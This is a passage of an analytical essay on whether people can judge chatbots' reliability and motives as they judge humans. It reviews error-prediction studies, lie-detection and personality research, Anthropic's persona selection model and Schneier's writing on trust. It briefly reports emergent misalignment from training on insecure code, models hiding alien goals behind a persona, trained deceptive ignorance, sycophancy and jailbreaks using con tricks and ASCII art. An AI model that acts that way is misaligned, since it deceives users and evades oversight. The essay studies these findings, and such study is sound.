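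The researchers then used BERT's predictions in place of human judgments to score eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers. They varied how much mistakes counted. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored lowest, at 0.47. But for a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99 percent sure that it was right, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and so do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

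This conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99 percent level is tiny, and GPT-4 still scored highest at the 90 percent level. When mistakes count so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. It hardly reflects the number of wrong answers, even though GPT-4 could answer more questions correctly than the smaller models. The result shows that people would have been slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's wrong answers, but not that relying on GPT-4 would have done more harm. All eight models are also old.

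The individual failures are more convincing. Llama-2, then a leading open model from Meta, correctly tracked which position each player held after a series of swaps in a soccer match, but failed on a nearly identical puzzle. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly, but misjudged which of two characters had done something clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

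A school exam can sample just a few questions because students who answer them correctly can usually handle the rest of the subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test designed for humans is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways humans do. It reports that models often passed such tests yet misunderstood the material in ways that no human who answered correctly would. An impressive exam result may therefore lead people to expect too much of a model.

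Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment with answers from 15 people and from language models to questions in high-school chemistry and logic. Other participants saw one answer and estimated whether the same source would get another question right, without knowing whether the source was human or AI. Their estimates were more accurate when the source was human, both when they were confident that an answer would be correct and when they expected a mistake.

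Participants didn't know the source, so beliefs about AI can't explain the difference. The same way of generalizing worked better on people than on models. Testing the claim that intuitions about people don't transfer to AI requires this comparison, and the result supports the claim. But the evidence is limited to 15 people and two subjects, and the models were from the same period as those in the rest of the study.

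### Expecting hard questions to be hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that one rule people use to generalize about AI is to assume that whatever is difficult for humans is also difficult for AI. They call this human projection.

The assumption makes some mistakes seem more revealing than others. Suppose half the students in a class are strong and half are weak. Strong students correctly answer 95 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones, while weak students correctly answer 70 percent and 20 percent. If a student fails an easy question, the chance that the student is strong drops from 50 percent to 14 percent. Failing a hard question lowers it only to 33 percent. A teacher is therefore right to worry more about mistakes on easy questions. But if a model fails easy and hard questions equally often, a mistake on an easy question is no worse a sign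 than a mistake on a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that the difficulty of a math question for people did not predict whether ChatGPT 3.5 would get it wrong. They gave it 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests, and measured each question's difficulty by how many adults got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly and the adults 67 percent. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including the easiest, and none of the adults showed this pattern.

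They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. On average, participants gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance of being right on the easiest questions and 65 percent on the hardest, so they expected too much of it on easy questions and too little on hard ones. Estimates for the randomly chosen person fell further, from about 85 to 30 percent. But among participants who were unusually optimistic about that person, estimates fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT. People may therefore just have thought of ChatGPT as somebody very good at mathematics, rather than partly doubting that questions hard for people would be hard for it.

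People's expectations of ChatGPT also rose more after it answered a single hard question correctly than after it answered an easy one correctly, and they fell more after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one. The difference was smaller for failures, but in both cases people adjusted their expectations as they would for a student.

Another experiment tested whether people would stop making this mistake with experience. Over 60 rounds, participants assigned problems to a human or the AI and found out each time whether their choice had succeeded. The researchers had selected the problems so that humans solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. At the end, participants chose whether a human or the AI would do ten more problems of each kind. These success rates imply the following average results.

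| Choice | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Humans for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

About half the participants dealt with an AI that had a name and displayed its answers as if typing them. Of these participants, 34 percent ended up using the AI for everything, and 55 percent made the best choice. Among those who dealt with a nameless black box, only 15 percent used it for everything, and 73 percent made the best choice. So the human-like presentation seems to have made people worse at learning what the AI could do, which is a different harm from making them trust it more in general. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the difference in best choices was only just statistically significant, so researchers should repeat the experiment.

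Projection can also make people trust a chatbot too little. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot, which sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on baby food are equally useless, but a person is much more likely to make the first mistake. The researchers showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of Dewey's real mistakes. One group saw mistakes that other parents had rated as reasonable, and the other saw mistakes that were no less helpful but less reasonable.

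Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75 percent larger among parents who saw the strange mistakes. Of these parents, 39 percent chose a link to Dewey over parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. Afterwards 1.3 percent (about 6 people) used it, compared with 3.3 percent (about 15).

Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. That is true of Dewey, but the parents had seen only its mistakes. A strange mistake would be a good reason for caution if chatbots that make strange mistakes also tend to be worse overall. Testing this would require comparing many chatbots, and the experiment included only one.

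A more recent experiment did not find the expected reaction to easy mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

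People bid less after seeing more failures, averaging 27 cents after one, 24 after three and 21 after five. The kind of diagram the tool failed on made little difference to their bids. People bid 23 cents after seeing it fail on simple diagrams and 25 after seeing it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a questionnaire, though, failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more.

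Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People trust calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, so the pattern was easy to notice. Chatbot users see answers to unrelated questions, and no one tells them the error rate.

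People may also have reacted too weakly to the number of errors. A risk-neutral person who expected the same success rate as in the demonstration would have bid 45 cents after one failure, 35 after three and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own descriptions and may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

### Whether ability has become more even

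Researchers call a model's mixture of strengths and weaknesses a jagged frontier. The phrase comes from an experiment with 758 consultants, described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). With a language model's help, the consultants did much better on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it could not. The unevenness therefore affected trained professionals working on realistic business problems, not only people answering trivia for a survey.

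Models have improved since then, and some gaps have narrowed. The best score on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was 13.3 percent when The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* appeared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best score at about 50 percent. But it also reports that a version of Google's Gemini had by then won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and people would expect anyone that good at mathematics to read a clock much more reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes leading systems as excelling on difficult tests while failing at some basic tasks.

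These examples can't show whether ability has become more even overall, because people pick them for being striking, and developers have a reason to fix a weakness once it is famous. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to measure unevenness systematically. They have found several kinds, including larger models that do worse than smaller ones on certain tests and models that become less accurate when they spend more steps on a problem. A fair test would measure how well a task's difficulty for people predicts models' errors over several generations of models, using a broad set of tasks chosen without regard to how models do on them.

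The evidence on the newest models is mixed. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles, grouped by how many of three human judgments were correct. Models generally did better on the puzzles that people found easier. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18 percent of the puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong and 47 percent of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, solved 72.5 percent of the puzzles that all three got wrong, so a user who expected it to fail where people did would usually have been wrong. The researchers looked for a special feature of these puzzles and found none.

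Learning one model's weaknesses may not help people much in predicting another's. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense traps like the one in its title, where walking means leaving the car at home. Several weaker open models tended to fail on the same questions, but Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with other models' failures. This could be partly because a model that fails on fewer questions has fewer failures to share.

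Better models could also make the remaining errors harder to predict. If a model is right 80 percent of the time, a user who checks every answer will find ten errors in about 50 answers, which might be enough to notice a pattern. If the model is right 99 percent of the time, finding ten errors takes about 1,000 answers, so the user gets much less practice in recognizing the questions it gets wrong.

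## Whether humans are just as erratic

A model's unpredictable errors are a special problem only if people are easier to predict. The forum commenter who replied that humans are just as erratic was disputing that assumption, and a good deal of psychological research supports the commenter. People fail to notice lies, judge the same case differently on different days, and often act out of character. Some people also do worse than a model at particular tasks, as the average adult did on Dreyfuss and Raux's school mathematics questions.

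The strongest form of this reply is that people have never been good judges of each other but manage anyway, so they can also manage with chatbots, which are just one more unreliable source.

### Detecting lies

In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled studies in which 24,483 participants judged on the spot, without training or equipment, whether someone was lying. The participants were right 54 percent of the time, believing 61 percent of the true statements and catching 47 percent of the lies.

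This is reliably better than guessing. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* notes that an average from nearly 300 tests is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it isn't much use to a listener. Participants believed 53 percent of the lies, almost as many as the true statements. If half of what people hear is false, a statement they believe has only about a 54 percent chance of being true.

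Experience doesn't seem to make people better at spotting lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* gives an average accuracy of 54.5 percent for people whose work should have taught them to spot lies, such as police officers and psychiatrists, and 53.3 percent for novices. The best individual score was about 75 percent, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*, and with so many participants somebody could have reached that by guessing.

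In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6. The same measure gives 0.54 for people judging whether strangers are lying, the average of 61 and 47 percent. Yes-or-no verdicts carry less information than percentage estimates, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Still, people appear to be no worse at spotting a chatbot's errors than at spotting a stranger's lies.

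This comparison is flawed because a lie is not the human equivalent of a chatbot's error. A liar knows the truth and works to hide it, while someone who is honestly mistaken has less to hide and often sounds unsure. Steyvers and colleagues did not include human speakers, so their experiments can't show how well people spot honest mistakes.

Lie-detection experiments also make people look worse at judging honesty than they are in daily life. Levine (2014), a communication researcher, argues that people normally presume others are honest, and that this is useful because it lets them communicate efficiently. The presumption leads to many errors in laboratories, where half the statements are usually lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, partly concerns the effects of this artificial balance.

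Suppose that 90 percent of what someone hears is honest. If they judged each statement the way Bond and DePaulo's participants did, they would be right only 60 percent of the time, because they would reject so many honest statements. If they believed everything, they would be right 90 percent of the time. (Outside an experiment about lying, people are presumably less suspicious than the participants were.)

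People also have other ways of discovering lies. In a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues, students recalled a lie they had uncovered. Most had learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and hardly any had relied on the liar's manner alone.

So trusting other people works mainly because most statements are honest and because evidence turns up afterwards. This supports the commenter's low opinion of human intuition. It also means that the same trust would work with a chatbot if the chatbot were nearly always right, or if its errors came to light as easily as a friend's lies.

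### How consistent people are

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research and concluded that scores on personality tests rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 means that the score accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in behaviour. Many psychologists took this as a threat to the idea of personality itself.

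Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that both Mischel's critics and his supporters were looking at too little behaviour at a time. He had people record their feelings and actions daily over several weeks. One day's record predicted another's poorly, but averages over about two weeks often correlated above 0.8 with averages over other days. Chance events make someone irritable on Monday and cheerful on Tuesday, but their effects cancel out over many days.

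A standard formula shows how quickly this happens. If behaviour on two single occasions correlates at r, and all the occasions are equally comparable, the averages of two sets of k occasions correlate at

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If people's helpfulness on one occasion correlates at only 0.2 with their helpfulness on another, their average helpfulness over five occasions correlates at 0.56 with their average over five others. With 15 occasions in each average, the correlation is 0.79.

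People judge others on very different amounts of evidence, which matters when comparing humans with chatbots. After sharing an office for years, someone can predict how a colleague will usually behave, though perhaps not what the colleague will do on a given day. Someone who has just met a stranger has only one meeting to go on. The claim that humans are erratic is most accurate for strangers and single acts.

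Experts are inconsistent too, even in their own field. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company whose underwriters separately priced the same risks. Executives expected any two of them to differ by about 10 percent. The typical difference was 55 percent of the pair's average, as when one quotes $7,250 and the other $12,750. The book also describes a study in which 208 American federal judges considered 16 invented cases and unanimously agreed to impose a prison term in only three.

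Those figures measure disagreement between people, but experts also disagree with themselves. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen asked seven software developers to estimate how long tasks would take, then quietly repeated some of the tasks weeks later. The two estimates for the same task differed by 71 percent on average. Seven people is a very small sample, but all of them were experienced professionals.

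People are steadier when the question is about themselves. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 Americans answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and behaviour, and answer them again two weeks later. On average they gave the same answer 81 percent of the time.

The wording of a question can change people's answers as well. In their essay on AI mistakes on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders write that a small change in a question can change a model's answer completely, but they concede that pollsters know people react to wording too. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62 percent of Americans said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy. When the question was whether it should forbid them, which means the same thing but sounds harsher, only 46 percent said yes.

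Rugg's result is evidence that people are inconsistent, but not that they are unpredictable. The shift has an understandable cause, and a pollster who knows about the effect can expect it next time.

### How consistent models are

A model may answer the same question differently each time because it picks each piece of text partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. Developers can control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable piece, so the same wording nearly always gets the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong. Consistent answers to the same question may therefore reflect only the temperature setting. Checking whether the model's behaviour stays the same when the wording or the situation changes is more informative.

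Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, studied this by giving personality questionnaires to six small models. They tested each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Each version answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three prompts and three temperatures. Assistant training made the answers significantly steadier on five of the six traits measured, all but agreeableness. (The paper puts the drop in variability at 40 to 45 percent in one place and 60 to 66 percent in another.) The training also made the models describe themselves as more open and agreeable, and less neurotic.

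They then tested whether these self-descriptions predicted behaviour by giving twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several tasks borrowed from psychology. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would earn points and others would lose them. To test sycophancy, the researchers had the model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether it switched sides. Other tasks measured stereotyping, whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether that confidence changed when it reviewed its answer.

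For each trait and task, Han and colleagues used earlier research on humans to predict the direction of the relationship between them. Only about 24 percent of the relationships were statistically significant, and of those, 52 percent went in the predicted direction, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did better, with 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for the largest Qwen model, although only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

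Instructions to adopt a personality had a similar effect. When Han and colleagues told a model to be agreeable, it described itself as far more agreeable but gave in to users about as often as before.

Comparing these results with Mischel's 0.3 doesn't show that models are more erratic than people, because the two measure different things. Mischel's correlations compare many people who differ in personality. When Han and colleagues analyse a single model, its self-descriptions differ only because of the prompt, the temperature and chance. That is more like asking whether a person who rates themselves slightly more agreeable than usual one day will also behave more agreeably that day. If a model describes itself almost identically every time, there are hardly any differences to predict from, however well the description fits its behaviour. Pooling the models avoids this problem, but 12 models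 are a very small sample.

Han and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, so the comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks. They used a set of expected directions as their benchmark, and humans might not have matched all of them either. In a 2017 study of about 1,500 adults, Renato Frey and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to take risks was only weakly related to how they played games like the one with the cards.

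We also can't compare how consistently people and models repeat their answers. According to Nautilus, the Mainz study found a high correlation between questionnaire answers given a day apart, but it retested only one chatbot. Park and colleagues gave people a different set of questions twice, two weeks apart, and counted identical answers. Their participants might have remembered what they said the first time or changed their minds in between. A chatbot in a new conversation usually has no record of the old one, and the model behind it stays the same until the developer updates it. A proper comparison would give people and models the same questions at the same intervals, reworded in the same ways.

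One result on models does resemble Mischel's. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites research in which the story surrounding a task explained several times more of a model's behaviour than the personality it had been told to adopt. Psychologists who followed Mischel likewise argued that the situation matters more than the person. But Epstein's averages of people's behaviour showed much of the consistency that Mischel had disputed. Researchers could easily test whether averaging over many situations would do the same for a model's personality, since they can put a model through thousands of situations in an afternoon.

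### The case for treating a chatbot as a character

The most developed argument that social intuitions do carry over is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It starts with how models learn. A model can do a good job of continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, only if it can work out what each of them wants and believes. By training on enormous amounts of such text, a model learns to imitate many characters. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant.

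On this view, the user is talking to something like a character in a story. It makes sense to ask what Hamlet wants, and the answer helps to predict what he will do, but it would be a mistake to attribute his wishes and beliefs to the printing press. It may likewise be a mistake to attribute wishes and beliefs to the language model. Marks and colleagues credit several earlier writers with the idea.

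Their best evidence is that training a model on one thing changes its behaviour elsewhere. When researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws that nobody had requested, it also began to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. It's hard to see why an ordinary program would do this, but it is easier to understand in a character, since a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. The theory also explains why the effect disappears if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, since writing it on request isn't a sign of malice.

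Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models became more sycophantic, which also fits this pattern. People who know someone kind and eager to please might have predicted it.

There is also evidence from inside the models. Researchers have found internal patterns that become active when a model processes text about, for example, sycophantic people. Artificially strengthening such a pattern makes the Assistant sycophantic. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple programs could detect emotional content in models' internal activity equally well before and after assistant training. It concludes that models learn about emotion from ordinary text, as the theory predicts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that stable regions exist among these internal patterns, each corresponding to a coherent personality. If so, a user's sense of dealing with a particular individual would have a basis in the system.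 But none of this shows that users can predict what that individual will do.

One experiment suggests that Claude's preferences are fairly stable. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin. On heads, Claude would calculate the odds of a dice roll; on tails, it would work out how to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so it had no reason to favour either result. It gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. Over many variations, it still favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the version from before assistant training usually gave the two results close to even odds.

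The theory has more trouble explaining mistakes that no person would make. Marks and colleagues mention models claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned correctly that it does, answered no, and then apologised and said yes. They compare such cases to a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C and whose brilliant scientist character therefore gets the boiling point wrong, because a character can't know more than its author.

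This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support and strange behaviour can be explained as a bad imitation of a human. Marks and colleagues do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying a character would count against the theory, but a user would find such text hard to recognise.

Even if they are right, social intuition would help a user predict what a model will try to do, but not how well it will do it. Marks and colleagues say the theory predicts human-like intentions, carried out only as well as the model's abilities allow. A user might correctly predict that a chatbot will refuse to help a poisoner or try to comfort someone who is sad, and still not know whether it will get a sum right. Most of the errors in the last two sections were errors of ability.

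Marks and colleagues also describe how a chatbot could mislead people without any dishonest character to detect. For example, a model might have learned to imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to imitate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to imitating Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's ignorance is sincere, so even a user who is good at spotting liars would notice nothing wrong.

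This example is imaginary, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a real chatbot's behaviour comes from its character, the Assistant. At one extreme, the only goals are the Assistant's. At the other, the model has alien goals and hides them by playing the Assistant. The researchers think their evidence does little to settle which is closer to the truth. They also work for a company that puts great effort into giving Claude a character, so they have a reason to find that the character matters.

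*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the theory as roughly true for now but calls it incomplete. It is mainly about future AI far more capable than people, but one of its arguments applies to current chatbots. Developers train reasoning models by letting them work on problems at length and reinforcing whatever led to good results. The reasoning this reinforces need not resemble the thinking of any character in the training text.

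In the comments on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, one reader said that a chat model's personality is far more stable than that of a model without assistant training, and predicted that its traits would mostly persist through further training. A commenter who disagreed conceded that Claude had kept a somewhat similar personality even after learning to reason this way. Nobody in the exchange offered measurements. Marks and colleagues also report an impression when they say they have not noticed the theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training.

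Experiments that assign models a personality by instruction give the theory mixed support. Han and colleagues found that such instructions changed models' descriptions of themselves far more than their behaviour. This result counts against predicting a chatbot's behaviour from its self-description, but the experiment may not be a fair test of the theory, which is mostly about characters that come from training.

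Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, gave 13 models descriptions of a person to imitate. When they changed one trait, such as attitude to risk, the models also made different choices on unrelated matters, such as colour. The effect almost vanished when the description also gave a clear preference on the unrelated matter. We would expect an author to fill in a character this way, and a novelist might well give a reckless heroine a red car. But we wouldn't expect a real person who became more careful with money to want a different colour of car. A user's intuitions about people in general wouldn't predict the change in the models' choices, although a user who shared the models' stereotypes might guess it.

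The experiments discussed here examine the models, but don't test how well ordinary users can predict what the models will do. Researchers could show people how a chatbot behaved in several situations, ask them to predict its behaviour in a new one, and do the same with a human whose behaviour the researchers had recorded. If people predicted both equally well, this would be good evidence that folk psychology carries over.

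### Equal rates and different patterns

Even if future research found that people and models are equally unreliable, it would not follow that we can judge them in the same way, because two sources can make the same number of errors in very different situations.

Suppose an accountant and a model each make five errors in 100 invoices. Four of the accountant's errors are in the 20 invoices that are long and in a foreign currency, so a manager who checks those 20 will miss only one error. If the model's errors are spread evenly over all the invoices, only one will be among those 20, and the manager will miss four. Real models are probably somewhere in between, because their errors are partly on the things people find hard. A manager who knew the model's weak spots could also check the invoices it was most likely to get wrong.

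Schneier and Sanders make the same point about institutions. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards because experience has taught them which mistakes surgeons make. Accountants use double-entry bookkeeping, and courts have appeals. Such safeguards should work on a model to the extent that it makes human-like mistakes. People have talked models into breaking their rules with tricks that con artists use on people, such as pretending to be someone else or claiming that a request is only a joke. But models have also answered dangerous questions spelled out in pictures made of keyboard characters, which training against con artists would not prepare anyone to expect.

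Copies of a model also tend to make the same errors. Suppose five doctors each misread 20 percent of a certain kind of scan, and their errors are independent. The majority will misread only about 6 percent of the scans. Five copies of a model that always misreads the same 20 percent will agree every time, and the majority will still misread 20 percent.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and fall for the same illusions, so their errors aren't independent. A model's answers vary somewhat from one run to the next, so its copies don't always agree. Still, the disagreement among underwriters that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein found alarming can reveal errors, because a customer who gets two very different quotes knows that at least one is wrong. When two copies of a model share an error, comparing their answers doesn't reveal it, and if many hospitals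 use the same model, they may all miss the same tumours. However, a developer who finds the error may be able to correct it for every hospital at once, whereas retraining all the doctors would take much longer.

The other weak step in the counter-argument is from our poor judgment of people to our judgment of models, since we could judge people poorly and models even worse. In the experiments by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux, people's expectations fit humans better than models. Neither study tested how well people judge somebody they know. Familiarity probably helps more in judging humans than in judging models, since developers often replace a model before a user has had years to get to know it.

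The commenter was right, though, that poor reliability alone is no reason to prefer a person to a chatbot, because the person may be less reliable. It's also true that we can't defend human intuition by assuming that people judge each other well from their manner. Somebody choosing between a chatbot and a neighbour should compare how often each is right about that kind of question, and sometimes the chatbot will be right more often. If they choose the chatbot, they still need to know where it makes errors so they can decide which answers to check.

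## Trust in motives and the company behind the chatbot

When people decide whether to trust a source, they care about its motives as well as how often it is right. A patient wants a surgeon who operates well and who isn't recommending the operation because the clinic needs the money. This is more complicated with a chatbot, because the company that runs it has motives but nobody is sure whether the chatbot itself does.

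### Disappointment and betrayal

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from relying on them. People who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill towards them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, depended only on those habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them. Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as accepting that somebody could harm us through ill will or indifference while not expecting them to.

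People can both rely on and trust the same person. In Baier's example, customers rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him guard his food against poisoners. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't cost him money. On an ordinary day both motives lead him to do the same thing, so customers can't tell from his behaviour how much goodwill he has.

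Baier adds that people usually trust someone with something in particular, and leave that person some freedom to decide how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. People who ask a chatbot to compare pension plans also let it choose which plans to mention and which drawbacks to leave out. They can't check these choices without doing much of the work themselves.

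Motives also matter to someone who only wants good predictions. Suppose two travel agents each find the best hotel for 90 of every 100 customers. One makes ten honest mistakes, while the other sends ten customers to worse hotels that pay her a commission. If worse hotels start offering commissions in half of all cases, the honest agent will still be right 90 times, but the other will be right only 50 times. A customer could have predicted this difference from the reasons for each agent's mistakes, but not from their number alone.

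Philosophers have objected to using goodwill as the test of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the objections that we can trust strangers without presuming they wish us well, and that a con artist relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley proposed that trust depends instead on a commitment by the trusted person. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, someone eats the leftovers of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. They rely on the colleague for food but don't trust the colleague to provide it, because the colleague never committed to doing so.

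Russell Hardin's account is the easiest to apply to a company. On his view, trustworthy people look after our interests because they want to continue their relationship with us, and a company that wants to keep its subscribers has the same reason to look after theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that somebody can want a relationship to continue and still disregard some of the other person's interests. Its example is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that he can keep having sexual fantasies about them. A chatbot company could similarly give people excellent answers while encouraging them to chat longer than is good for them.

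### Schneier's friends and services

Schneier's essay, which set off the forum argument, is about this gap between how a service treats people and why. It starts from his 2012 book *Liars and Outliers*, in which he named four things that make people behave in a trustworthy way: morals, concern for reputation, laws and security technology. He later realised that the first two work differently from the others. Morals and reputation operate between people who have some connection, and they support what he calls interpersonal trust, or trust in someone's intentions and character. Laws and security technology constrain people whether or not anybody knows them, and they support social trust, or confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably.

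Schneier doesn't regard social trust, which relies on rules and procedures, as an inferior kind of trust, and large societies couldn't do without it. A friend and the post office will both probably deliver a package across town, but only a system like the post office can grow into a worldwide delivery service. Diners at a fast-food restaurant know nothing about the character of the teenagers in the kitchen. They trust the health codes and the company's procedures, and Schneier thinks the food is probably safer than in an expensive restaurant.

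Schneier then argues that people confuse the two kinds of trust because they use one word for both. They come to think of companies as friends, which he calls a category error, and companies encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts because it is profitable. In his view, internet companies already exploit the error with what he calls "double agents", services that appear to work for the user but also work for their owners. One example is a search engine that puts paid results first. Because a chatbot talks like a person, he expects people to mistake it for a friend even more readily and its owner to profit from the mistake.

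In the 2025 version of the essay, Schneier gives three reasons why AI will make matters worse. The first is conversation, because users can't tell whether a chatbot recommends a hotel because it is the best choice or because the hotel paid the company, and a conversational manner helps to hide the difference. The second is power. People must trust the local police because there are no others, and he thinks they will often have no choice about AI either. The third is intimacy, because a personal assistant is most useful when it knows nearly everything about its user, including their moods.

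These reasons don't all depend on the category error. A company has power over someone who must use its AI to apply for a loan, even if they see the AI as a machine. One commenter on Hacker News complained that writers like Schneier overlook people who go along with a company out of apathy or resignation, which can look like trust. Hidden payments also mislead people who have no warm feelings towards a service, as has happened with search engines for years. Conversation may make these payments harder to notice, because a search engine displays a page of results with some marked as advertisements, whereas a chatbot may name a single hotel in an ordinary sentence.

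Schneier offers examples and predictions, but no measurements, to show that people take chatbots for friends. The experiments described earlier give him limited support. People felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI, and a more human-like design did not lead them to entrust more money to a chatbot. But those encounters lasted minutes, and he is writing about assistants that people would use all day for years.

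He proposes regulation as the remedy, since he thinks governments exist to create social trust and markets won't produce it by themselves. He wants laws that require companies to disclose when they use AI, how they trained it and what biases it has. Other laws would limit how far AI services may spy on or manipulate people, and set minimum security standards. These standards matter because even if the company is honest, outsiders can turn an assistant against its user, for example by tampering with its training data. He also wants governments, universities or non-profit groups to build public models as a counterweight to the corporate ones.

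All these rules should apply to the people and companies that control AI. A law that held the AI responsible would repeat the category error, because AIs don't have agency and some human is always answerable for what they do. Schneier accuses the European Union's AI Act of this mistake, which seems unfair because the Act places its duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems.

In the 2023 version, Schneier also suggested a data fiduciary, modelled on doctors and lawyers, who have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests because they need access to so much private information. A Hacker News commenter who works in insurance liked this idea best, and compared today's assistants to an insurance agent who works for one company, and the proposed ones to an independent broker, who often owes the client something close to a fiduciary duty. Such a duty would change what the company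 gains and loses by serving the user badly, without requiring anyone to find out whether a chatbot has goodwill.

### Objections to the category error

The forum commenter who saw no categories here, only expectations, was rejecting Schneier's whole argument. Some philosophers hold a similar view, called a risk-assessment theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think we trust people whenever we believe the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their reasons for doing what we want. Critics say these theories can't distinguish trust from mere reliance, and so can't explain why we feel betrayed by people but only disappointed by clocks.

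Mistaking a service for a friend, or a friend for a service, leads to wrong predictions even if, as the commenter could reply, betrayal is only a feeling and trust is nothing more than expectation. We have some reason to expect a friend to help even when it is inconvenient, while we have reason to expect help from a service as long as the contract, the law and the owner's interests require it. As the example of the travel agents shows, these expectations rest on different evidence, and different events will upset them. For many purposes, though, the expectations are all that matter. A traveller choosing between a friend's advice and a chatbot's can just compare how often each is correct.

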